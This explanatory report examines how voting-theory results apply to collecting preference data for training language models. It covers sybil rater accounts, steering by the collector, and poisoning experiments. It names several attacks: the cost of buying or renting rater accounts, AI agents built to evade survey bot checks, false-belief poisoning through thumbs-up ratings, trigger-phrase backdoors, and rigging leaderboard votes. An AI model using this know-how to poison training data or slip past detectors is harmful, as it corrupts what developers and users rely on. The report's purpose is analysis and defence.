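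They tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also played raters with different interests. Standard fitting gave the highest average score to descriptions about romance, but descriptions about art came first after they added near-copies to the data. With the weights, adding the near-copies hardly changed the scores. They built this example to illustrate the problem and say it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice.

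The correction does nothing against fake raters. The proof assumes that the percentages in the data match those in the population, and one person running ten accounts changes the percentages in the data. The collector also can't simply apply the same idea to raters by giving less weight to those who resemble each other, because sixty honest people who agree look just like one person with sixty accounts if the collector sees only their rankings. Treating each group of identical ballots as one would also ignore the size of the majority, as any rule immune to both duplicates and abstention must, by the lemma. To discount the fake accounts and still count the honest raters, the collector needs information that isn't on the ballots.

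## Is preference data collected the way these theorems assume?

Mostly not. The theorems describe one election in which every voter ranks the same candidates and a rule picks the winner. Companies that collect preference data usually run thousands of very small elections, often with a single voter, and then train a model on all the results together. These are the main differences:

| The theorems assume | Usual practice |
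|---|---|
| Every voter ranks every candidate | Raters compare two answers or rank a short list |
| All voters take part in one election | Different raters see different prompts |
| The ballots list all the candidates | The trained model writes answers that nobody has judged |
| The attacker knows every ballot | The company can know them all, but an outsider usually can't |
| The rule elects a winner | The model gives each possible answer a probability |

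### How many raters judge the same answers

Working out which raters to remove can be hard only when many raters have ranked many answers to the same prompt. Preference data rarely has both many raters and many answers per prompt. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that typical datasets contain pairwise comparisons instead of complete rankings.

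Some companies do use longer lists. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons. But *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that usually only one rater judges each comparison, because a second would double the cost. If one rater ranks all nine answers, there are 362,880 possible ballots but only one voter, so an attacker who wants to delete voters can only choose whether to delete that one.

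Different raters may also judge different pairs of answers to the same prompt. Xiao and colleagues show that just three such judgements can form a cycle. Every victory in this cycle has a margin of 1, so Schulze's method produces a three-way tie.

Small electorates help an attacker who runs several accounts. Suppose these accounts make up 5% of all raters and the company assigns prompts at random. With one rater per prompt, the attacker decides about 5% of the prompts. With three raters comparing the same two answers, the attacker holds a majority on only about 0.7% of the prompts. However, a single fake vote also decides the result whenever the two honest raters disagree.

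Sometimes no person votes on the answers. In constitutional AI, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as an alternative to human feedback, developers write a list of principles and a language model judges which of two answers fits them better. Fake raters have no vote in these comparisons. However, people still have to agree on the principles, so their preferences about the principles have to be combined, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (June 2026). Their survey still treats comparisons by human annotators as the typical method, but it gives no figure for how many such comparisons companies collect.

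### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant came closer to the theorems than most projects, because several volunteers ranked the same replies and an explicit voting rule merged their rankings. More than 13,500 volunteers took part, according to Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. They produced most of the 161,443 messages in the data, including the replies in the assistant's role, and worked on a public website in small steps:

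1. A volunteer writes an opening prompt. Others check it for spam and unsuitable content, and a lottery picks which prompts to continue.
2. Other volunteers reply as the assistant or continue the conversation as the user.
3. Volunteers label the messages for spam, breaches of the guidelines and quality.
4. Volunteers who see all the replies to a message drag them into order from best to worst.
5. Once enough volunteers have ranked the replies, a program merges their rankings with a variant of ranked pairs.

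Kilcher and colleagues illustrate the last step with three rankings, two A > B > C and one B > A > C. All three voters put A above C and B above C, so the program accepts those two preferences first. It then accepts A above B, which has two votes, so the merged order is A, B, C.

OpenAssistant used ranked pairs, which is resistant to control, but its elections were too small for the resistance to matter. The published settings require three rankings and allow at most two replies to a message, though the team changed the settings during the project. With two replies and three rankings, ranked pairs is a majority vote among three people, so anyone who supplies two of the rankings decides the result. A third reply would hardly have made the attack harder to plan, because three voters can produce a cycle among three replies only if every victory is 2 to 1, and then the tie-break alone decides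 the order.

The website gave volunteers a weak reason to cheat. It awarded points and published leaderboards, and a reply earned extra points when other users ranked it highly. A volunteer could therefore gain points by using a second account to rank their own replies first.

Even without extra accounts, some OpenAssistant volunteers had far more influence than others. The theorems assume that each voter casts one ballot in one election, but these volunteers could vote in as many elections as they had time for, and a small number of "power users" contributed a significant share of the data. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represents these users' values, and that some users may have entered data automatically.

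Moderators could delete a single message or all of a user's messages at their discretion. They could look for misbehaving users on a "Trollboard", which listed people by the complaints and negative labels they had received. Deleted messages stayed in the database but were left out of the exported training data. In a sample of 74,781 messages, volunteers and moderators had removed 3,422, or about 4.6%.

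In the theorems' terms, deleting a reply removes a candidate rather than a voter. If a message has only two replies, a moderator who deletes one decides the contest, however users ranked them. Under the published settings, the website deleted any reply with more than four red flags, so five accounts could remove a reply without outvoting anyone. The team also banned users who posted text from ChatGPT, and it deleted their contributions. If it discarded their rankings as well, it, in effect, removed voters too.

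The team trained one model only on the conversations at the top of the merged rankings, so the winner under ranked pairs determined what that model learned to imitate. The team also trained reward models on the merged rankings. These models learned which reply was better but not by how much, since a vote of 2 to 1 gives the same training example as a vote of 3 to 0.

### From votes to a reward model

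A reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, whereas in ordinary voting all the candidates are on the ballot. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalisation: from judged answers to new ones, from the prompts in the data to other prompts, and from the sampled raters to everyone who will use the model. One set of parameters produces all the scores, so a judgement about one prompt also changes the scores of answers to other prompts. An attacker can therefore change the model's answer to a prompt without winning the vote on it.

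For example, suppose a reward model's only feature is whether an answer recommends a certain brand. On the prompt the attacker cares about, 100 honest raters compare an answer that recommends the brand with one that doesn't, and 60 prefer the one that doesn't. The attacker then submits 30 comparisons on other prompts, all in favour of the brand. No other comparisons involve the brand, so it wins 70 of the 130 comparisons in total, and the reward model gives a higher score to answers that recommend it. This includes answers to the first prompt, where the brand lost by 60 to 40 and the attacker cast no votes.

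A real reward model has many more features and may learn that a recommendation suits some prompts and not others. Honest judgements about the brand on other prompts would also count against the attacker. Generalisation therefore doesn't always reduce the number of fake judgements an attacker needs, but the votes on a single prompt no longer determine that number.

A reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order to a unanimous vote. Ge and colleagues prove this for models that add up weighted features, using an example of six answers that form three pairs of nearly identical answers. Every voter prefers c′ to c, though c′ has slightly less of the first feature and only an even smaller advantage on the second. The comparisons among the other answers give the first feature a positive weight that outweighs the second, so the fitted model ranks c above c′.

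A reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order from the one every rater prefers, so a large majority protects an answer less than it would under a Condorcet rule.

A rater can also exploit the shared parameters on purpose. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each value answers by a weighted sum of known features. In its example, one rater strongly disagrees with all the others and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about. The trained model can then be almost worthless to the raters on average, although a much better one was possible. The proof covers the worst case for one training method, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

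The last training step can magnify small errors in the reward model. In the ideal result, according to Halpern and colleagues, the model's probability of giving answer y is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is the reward and β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. In the brand example, the fitted rewards differ by ln(70/60), or about 0.15. If β is 20, training multiplies the odds of an answer that recommends the brand by about 22.

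### The voting rules implicit in training

Standard training implicitly applies a voting rule that resembles Borda's rule. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show that the two coincide in what they call the social choice setting, which has a single prompt, a separate score for each answer, and no penalty for moving away from the original model. They deliberately set aside generalisation between prompts.

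Halpern and colleagues' survey proves that the best-fitting scores rank answers by their Borda scores, which are their actual win rates against a randomly drawn rival. This follows because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, and the predicted rate rises with the answer's score.

This can hurt an answer that most raters like best. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red > green > blue, and three rank blue > red > green. A majority rank blue first, but red wins under Borda's rule by 7 points to 6.

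Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers first, and train the reward model only on the results. Xiao and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by the number of majority votes they win, which is Copeland's rule. The same happens if exactly one rater judges each pair, because every win rate is then 0 or 1 and a Borda score counts victories. Standard training then gives the highest score to a Condorcet winner if there is one. Xiao and colleagues call this largely incidental, since it results from saving money on raters. With only one rater per pair, the "majority" is also a single person's judgment.

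A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, skips the reward scores. Developers treat training as a game between possible models, won by the model whose answers people prefer. Ideally, people would prefer no rival's answers to the trained model's more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this method approximates a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each candidate a probability of winning. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, and in a cycle, several candidates share the probability.

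The election of eight shows how much these rules differ. The last column gives the result after the chair deletes one b > c > a voter:

| Rule | Training method it resembles | All eight voters | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Fitting all the comparisons | b wins | a wins |
| Copeland | Fitting majority votes | three-way tie | three-way tie |
| Maximal lotteries | Nash learning | a 50%, b 25%, c 25% | a 43%, b 14%, c 43% |
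| Schulze | none of these | a and b tie | a wins |

The deletion helps *a* under Borda's rule and Schulze's method, has no effect under Copeland's rule, and slightly lowers *a*'s chances under maximal lotteries. A plan that works under one rule can therefore fail or backfire under another.

A successful attack also becomes harder to define. In the theorems, success depends on whether p wins, but language models give many different answers to the same prompt. Xiao and colleagues argue that developers should often want this. For example, if three of five people prefer one answer and two prefer the other, the model could give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. An attacker may then be satisfied with raising an answer's share from 40% to 50%, which isn't a win under the theorems' definition.

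### The company as the chair

The company that collects the data acts as the chair in these theorems, who decides who votes. It adds voters when it recruits raters. Conitzer and colleagues list the usual channels for recruiting them, including the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and contractors such as Scale AI, and argue that the choice of raters deserves much more discussion.

When a company removes careless raters, it deletes voters, which can change many results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts on whether content was harmful. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether a company could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

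A company that filters finished data knows every ballot, as the theorems assume, but when it recruits raters or assigns them work, it has to predict their judgements. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested how much a collector can skew the data with such predictions. In their example, Alice tends to call health answers unsafe and Bob tends to call political answers unsafe. Both are honest, and each judges one answer. The data will probably contain more "unsafe" verdicts if Alice judges the health answer and Bob the political one than if they swap.

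The experiments use existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items, so the researchers could simulate different ways of sharing out the work:

1. They predict each person's judgements of new items from that person's earlier judgements of similar ones.
2. They assign people to items so that the sum of the predicted judgements is as high as possible. The number of items per person and of people per item stays fixed and, where the dataset has quotas, so does the number from each demographic group.
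3. They train a model on the real judgements of the chosen people and test it on other items.

Step 2 is a network-flow problem, which can be solved in polynomial time, so computational hardness gives no protection here. The collector benefits only from differences in how harsh a rater is across topics, because a rater who is equally harsh about everything adds the same amount to the total whichever topic they work on.

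In one dataset, 104 people judged whether a chatbot's answers were safe. Each person judged only three of the 104 training items, and three people judged each item. With one split of the data into training and test items, the trained model flagged 72.4% of test answers as unsafe, up from 15.6% under neutral assignments. With another split, the share rose only from 0% to 5%. In two larger designs with 144 people, it rose by 8.9 and 6.1 percentage points over a set of neutral assignments, and the second increase could be due to chance.

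On a dataset of hazard ratings for road videos, the collector could steer the model up by about 3.6 points or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the data. Steering can also make the model less accurate. In the designs with 144 people, the steered model was worse at ranking unsafe answers above safe ones.

The chair in these theorems also has much less power than a company. A company chooses the prompts, the answers to compare, the voting rule and the training method. It can change any of these to get a particular result, without solving a hard problem about voters.

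### When batching raters is partition

Companies often divide raters into batches. This matches the partition problem in the theorems only if every batch ranks the same answers, only the winner from each batch goes on, and all the raters then vote on the finalists. For example, a company might ask two offices to each choose the best of the same five drafts, then ask everyone to compare the two winners. How the raters are divided could then decide the result, as it did for c in the election of eight.

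Most batching doesn't match what these theorems assume. If each batch gets its own prompts, the batches are separate elections. If all the batches rank the same answers and the company pools the ballots, the grouping has no effect on the result.

A third possibility is that the company takes a majority vote within each batch and trains on the results, without a final. Suppose nine raters work in three batches of three, and four of them prefer x to y. If the company puts two of the four in one batch and two in another, x wins both batches by 2 to 1 and loses the third by 3 to 0. The training data favours x by two labels to one, although five of the nine raters prefer y. This is closer to real gerrymandering than the partition problem is, and with two answers such a grouping is easy to compute. If the company trained on the individual votes, x would get four of the nine however the company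 grouped the raters.

Earlier batches can also affect later ones. If a company trains a model on the first batch's judgements and that model writes the answers for the second batch, the first raters influence which answers the second raters can choose from. The partition theorems don't cover this either, because the two groups vote on different answers.

### Voting theory as a guide for collectors

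Conitzer and colleagues want companies to collect preference data in a way that better fits the theorems. They expect that choosing the voting rule openly would make the system fairer, its feedback more accurate and people more willing to accept the result. In their simplest proposal, a jury of several raters ranks the same answers, and a voting rule merges the rankings before the company trains a reward model. OpenAssistant did almost exactly this. Larger juries would make it harder for a few fake accounts to change the merged ranking for a prompt, but the reward model would still generalise from the merged rankings.

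Another proposal is to train a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The company then combines the predicted ratings for a representative sample of the people the system affects. Because the company chooses the sample, adding fake accounts would not by itself give anyone more weight. The accounts could still distort the predictions for whichever group they claim to belong to.

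The company could even hold a simulated election each time somebody uses the system. The language model would write several answers, the predictor would estimate how each of many people would rate them, and a voting rule would pick one. This election would meet nearly all the assumptions of the theorems, because it has a fixed list of candidates, complete ballots and one winner. But the voters are simulated, so an attacker would target the data used to make the predictions instead of the election.

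Conitzer and colleagues also discuss raters who misreport their opinions. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it a 6. If the company uses the average, the first rater can pull the result from 5 down to 4 by entering 0. If it uses the median, the result is 6 whether they enter 3 or 0, so they gain nothing by lying. But they could still bring the median down to 3 by opening two more accounts and entering 3 from each, which would make the ratings 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6. Conitzer and colleagues say that false-name-proofness, which means raters can't gain by using extra accounts, is a relevant concern for votes held over the internet, but they don't propose a rule that achieves it.

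Halpern and colleagues make a similar case for voting theory in their survey, but they consider honest disagreement and do not analyse strategic raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that if a training method never rewards any of k raters for misreporting, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit to the raters. Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule, which must either always follow one rater or always choose between the same two outcomes. Both can be very bad for the raters as a group. Even this bound assumes that the k raters are k different people.

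## How sure can a collector be that each rater is one person?

How sure a collector can be depends mostly on where the raters come from. Companies that hire annotators check identity documents, but people rent and sell accounts that have already passed the check. Some crowd platforms keep out nearly all automated accounts, and others don't. Almost anyone can open several accounts on a chatbot service and press thumbs up or down from each. Researchers have far more often measured how many accounts look automated than how many belong to the same person.

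### Annotators hired through vendors

AI companies buy much of their human feedback from vendors such as Scale AI, whose platform Outlier hires freelancers around the world. To open an Outlier account, a worker provides a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters tested these checks by answering offers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups under false names. Somebody with a Kenyan phone number, who went by Felix, wanted a person in Spain to open an account for him and provide the phone number and photo ID. Felix would connect through a residential proxy, which would make his internet traffic seem to come from a private home in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for the ID. Felix said he got ten such accounts ready every day.

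So the check can confirm that a real person with a valid ID exists, but somebody else may do the judging. Opening a second account requires another person's documents. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters pointed them out. One seller asked the reporters for $70 for a European account, then $30 for software and another $50, and never delivered the account. A seller in India offered access to an Indian account for $25. Many workers rent an account instead and share the wages with its owner.

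Vendors have responded with closer checks. A man who managed a team of workers in Kenya told AlgorithmWatch that Scale AI's platform Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why. Mercor, a competitor, interviews applicants on camera with an AI interviewer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI models, describes one worker who also had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 about Outlier's tracking and biometric checks. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and regulators haven't established any wrongdoing.

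None of these reports estimates what share of a vendor's accounts are rented or duplicated. A rented account isn't necessarily a duplicate. If forty people in Kenya each work on one rented account, forty people judge the answers, and only the names and countries on the accounts are wrong. The accounts become sybils if one person judges answers on several of them, or if a manager tells the workers which answers to prefer.

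### Crowd platforms and volunteer projects

Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) recruit people for surveys and small online tasks. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on duplicate participants. It reports the same five-minute survey run on both platforms in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. Closely related IP addresses appeared for 40.8% of participants on MTurk and none on Prolific. Related addresses can belong to one person with several accounts, but also to colleagues in one office or customers of the same proxy service, so the 40.8% may include people who aren't duplicates. All the participants had approval rates above 98%, which suggests that a high approval rate is poor evidence that each account belongs to a different person.

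People also trade accounts on these platforms. AlgorithmWatch's reporters saw Prolific accounts for sale. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the survey researcher Leib Litman found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker numbers.

Projects that let anyone sign up are more exposed to fake raters. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* describes a study that received 431 fraudulent sign-ups in about a month in 2024, despite several safeguards. The first came three days after launch, and a week later the study got 73 sign-ups in one day, compared with about 11 on a normal day. Clusters of sign-ups had identical start and finish times, and many gave invalid phone numbers. OpenAssistant also let anyone sign up. The moderation that Kilcher and colleagues describe can expose an account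 that posts spam, but not someone's second account if it ranks replies plausibly.

### Can a language model pass as a rater?

By 2025, an AI program could pass the usual tests in online surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini. It gave each artificial respondent an age, income and home state, kept track of earlier answers, and typed letter by letter with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots.

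Adding one sentence to the instructions was enough to bias the answers. The artificial respondents normally named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time, but only 11.7% of the time after Westwood told the model never to answer in a way that was negative towards China. Westwood also looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each, and calculated that between 10 and 52 biased respondents could have changed which candidate led in each poll. An attacker would still have needed accounts on the polling panels, and the panels would have had to select those accounts.

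Two large comparisons from 2026 suggest that doing this at scale is rare on the better platforms. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to be sure they were human. They kept the five tests that many AI agents failed but hardly any of these people did. The tests check for unnatural typing, answers to questions too hard for most people, and obedience to hidden instructions that only a machine would read, and they include a reCAPTCHA score. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. The share was 6.0% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 14.3% on Clickworker, 19.6% on Qualtrics's panel and 41.0% on MTurk. Some of those who failed were probably people who had pasted in text. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the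 end of July 2026.

Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, led the other comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It found AI agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. Even the flagged responses were of poor quality, whereas real AI agents did better than people on nearly every measure, so they looked more like the work of scripted bots. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. But Prolific built the detector and paid for the study, and Westwood said in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the detector. Zhang and colleagues' figure for Prolific is reassuring because it comes from university researchers and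 doesn't differ significantly from the rate for people tested in person.

By late 2026, attackers no longer had to build their own agents. Zhang and colleagues gave three commercial agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus) fewer than 150 words of instructions, and all three could complete the survey. The five tests caught every one of these runs, as well as six purpose-built agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. A seventh designer, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that evaded four of them every time. The designer didn't try to evade the fifth, reCAPTCHA, for legal reasons. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Collectors therefore have good reason to keep their tests secret and change them often.

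Video-based attention checks may also help. In an experiment by Çelebi and colleagues, cited in a footnote in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed such a check, but only 17% of AI agents did.

People who ask a chatbot for help are harder to catch than agents. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of their 712,930 submissions. They found that workers had used ChatGPT's help in 1% of submissions, and that 5% of the workers made 64% of those submissions. The true rate could be higher because most of the workers also used other AI services, or lower because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

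In 55% of the assisted submissions they studied, ChatGPT supplied a subjective answer, such as a preference or an evaluation, which is what collectors of preference data pay raters for. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions, and a rater who clicks on the better of two answers leaves no text to analyse. Workers also rarely lose pay for cheating. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

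### Users who press thumbs up or down

Chatbot companies can also learn from ordinary users who rate the answers they get, but identity checks are weakest for these raters. According to OpenAI's help page *What does phone verification look like?*, users no longer need a phone number to create a new account or use ChatGPT. A second account therefore requires little more than the time it takes to register.

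A phone check wouldn't add much to the price. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what sellers charge to pass the text-message check on more than 500 websites and apps. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. It was higher in Japan ($4.93) and Australia ($3.24), where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time.

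Outsiders can't measure how many of these users have several accounts, because only the company sees who pressed which button. The number of accounts may also matter less than in the other channels, because chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts, while a vendor's raters judge whatever the company assigns them. Someone who wants to influence answers about a brand can ask about it repeatedly from one account, unless the company limits how much each account counts.

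### Why people open extra accounts

The motive in nearly all the known cases is money. Outlier pays according to local wages, so a worker in Kenya earns much more through a Canadian account than through a Kenyan one. Litman concluded that apparent bots in surveys are often people abroad who speak little English and want to be paid. CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, cites estimates that 30–40% of online survey responses are fraudulent or unusable, and attributes most of the fraud to people working in organised click farms.

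People who only want to be paid don't care which answer wins, but they can still affect the result. Suppose 10,000 honest raters prefer x to y by 6,000 to 4,000, and one person adds 1,000 accounts that choose at random. The expected lead of x is still 2,000, although its share falls from 60% to about 59%. If the accounts instead always pick the longer answer to save time, and y is longer, the lead falls to 1,000. The same could happen if they all ask the same chatbot, since they would all repeat its mistakes.

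None of these studies and investigations describes anyone using duplicate rater accounts to steer a deployed model. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because each of an attacker's judgements could look reasonable on its own. Zhang and colleagues consider their undetected agent too expensive to make money from surveys, but an attacker who wants influence might accept losing $5.23 each time.

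### Whose views count

Fake accounts are one of many ways to skew the values that people try to give an AI system. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers systems meant to follow the combined values of a society. Their designers must decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). A dishonest designer could give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions or gerrymander the groups. Once the system is running, outsiders can change the society. In Baum's most extreme example, somebody kills everyone who holds rival values, and the system then follows the survivors' values. Baum noted in 2024 that few such systems existed and that most were for research.

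In these terms, creating fake accounts manipulates standing, because it makes the system count people who don't exist. But blocking those accounts doesn't settle who should count. Baum argues that designers can't leave that question to society's combined values, because those values depend on who is counted.

People trade Outlier accounts. Outlier's sister company Remotasks closed its business in Kenya in March 2024, and some Kenyans now work through Canadian or Italian Outlier accounts. A collector who weights raters by country would count their judgements as Canadian or Italian. If Outlier blocked all these accounts, the data would describe Canadians and Italians more accurately, but it would lose the Kenyans' views.

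### What an attack would cost

When five raters compare two answers to a prompt, an attacker with three of the five accounts decides the result. If 10,000 honest raters compare the same two answers and 5,400 of them prefer the one the attacker opposes, the attacker must add 801 accounts to overcome the margin of 800.

| Type of account | Price each | Source of price | 3 accounts | 801 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
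| Phone check only, US number | $0.26 | University of Cambridge | $0.78 | $208 |
| Phone check only, Japanese number | $4.93 | University of Cambridge | $14.79 | $3,949 |
| Indian Outlier account | $25 | AlgorithmWatch | $75 | $20,025 |
| European Outlier account | $70 | AlgorithmWatch | $210 | $56,070 |
| The same, with the seller's extra charges | $150 | AlgorithmWatch | $450 | $120,150 |

These are rough figures. The phone prices are averages across websites and don't cover accounts that also require an ID. The Outlier prices are individual sellers' asking prices, and the seller of the European account took $100 and delivered nothing. The table also leaves out the cost of doing the work. If each of the 801 accounts completed one survey using Zhang and colleagues' undetected agent, that would add about $5,000, or $4,200 after subtracting what the surveys pay. Comparing two answers should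 take an agent much less time than completing a survey.

Three accounts are enough only if the attacker can get all three onto the same prompt. If the collector picks five raters at random from a pool of 10,000, the chance that three particular accounts all land on a given prompt is about 6 in 100 billion. Even adding 801 fake accounts that vote for y would have a modest effect, raising the chance that y wins a prompt from about 43% to 50% if each honest rater has a 54% chance of preferring x.

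Renting accounts could be much cheaper than buying them. One worker told AlgorithmWatch that the Canadian owner of his account gave him half of its earnings. An attacker could make the same arrangement and be paid for casting the fake votes. Finding and keeping enough accounts would be harder. Felix claimed a rate of ten a day, at which 801 accounts would take about 80 days to set up, and Outlier could block them in the meantime.

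## How much do a few added or removed judgements change the result?

A few judgements are sometimes enough to change the result. Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 votes on AI models changed which model came first. In another experiment, 200 hostile ratings made a small language model pick a false statement over a true one in most tests. The number an attacker needs depends mainly on how close the result is and how many honest judgements concern the same question. These experiments all tested attacks on either a scoring formula or the training itself, and none tested attacks on Schulze's method or ranked pairs.

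### False beliefs from one user's ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether someone who can only write prompts and press thumbs up or down can plant false beliefs in a language model. Earlier experiments with poisoned preference data mostly assumed that the attacker also wrote the answers. An ordinary user must first get the model to produce the false statement before rewarding it. The first step also works on stronger models. With suitable prompts, GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of trials, but Hillel and colleagues didn't train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings.

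The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on a second model of the same size. The usual training set had 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 were hostile and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The main training method was KTO, which learns from separate thumbs up and thumbs down ratings instead of comparisons between answers. One of the false beliefs was that an invented animal, the wag, lives in the African jungle.

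For comparison, they also gave an attacker privileged access, which meant writing false answers straight into the training data. The results differed a lot:

| Attacker | Two-option questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | 97% false | 93% false |
| Ordinary user | 51% or 65% false, depending on the prompts (5% before training) | almost no effect until half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, then 16% false |

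So an ordinary user could make the model choose the false statement from two options, but could rarely make it state the falsehood unprompted. Open questions are closer to how people use chatbots. Even with up to 5,000 ratings, up to 40% of them hostile, the model still answered open questions from what it had learned before.

Computer code was an exception. After training on the usual 200 hostile ratings, the model left out a security check in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model prefer something it already does sometimes than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows. On two-option programming questions, the model chose the insecure version 53% of the time, about what guessing would give.

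The attack was also much weaker with DPO, which trains on comparisons. The model chose the false option on only 11% of two-option questions and gave false answers to only 5% of open ones, though Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a company that checked only general ability would miss the attack.

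These results come from small open models and a few false claims. Hostile feedback making up 10% of the total is a large share for one person to supply, unless the company collects little feedback on the topic or allows unlimited ratings from one account. Commercial systems may have filters that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test.

### Does the number or the share matter?

A smaller share of hostile ratings can also change the result. In a test with financial headlines, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after training on 100 hostile ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share.

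Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern with ordinary training text. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

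Neither pretraining nor this kind of fine-tuning uses preference votes, and rigging a vote seems to work differently. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the number of manipulated votes needed to move a model up a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes.

The two findings are consistent if the effect of an attack depends on how many honest judgements concern the same question. The trigger phrase doesn't occur in clean text, so no clean document trains the model to respond to it differently. Likewise, 10,000 honest ratings about a company's share price would counter 100 hostile ratings about it, but 10,000 ratings of answers about cooking would do little. In a vote, every honest ballot for a rival offsets a fake one.

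### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. It ranks them with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and assumes that one with score a beats one with score b with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). The site uses the scores that best fit all the votes. Developers commonly use the same formula to fit reward models, which score answers instead of AI models.

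Because the formula fits all the scores together, a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. Suppose 100 people compare each pair of three models. A beats B by 55 to 45 and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 60 to 40. A has the highest score. If an attacker adds 29 votes for B over C, B's score overtakes A's, even though none of the new votes involve A. Under a Condorcet rule, A would stay first no matter how many votes were added for B over C, because it would still beat both rivals.

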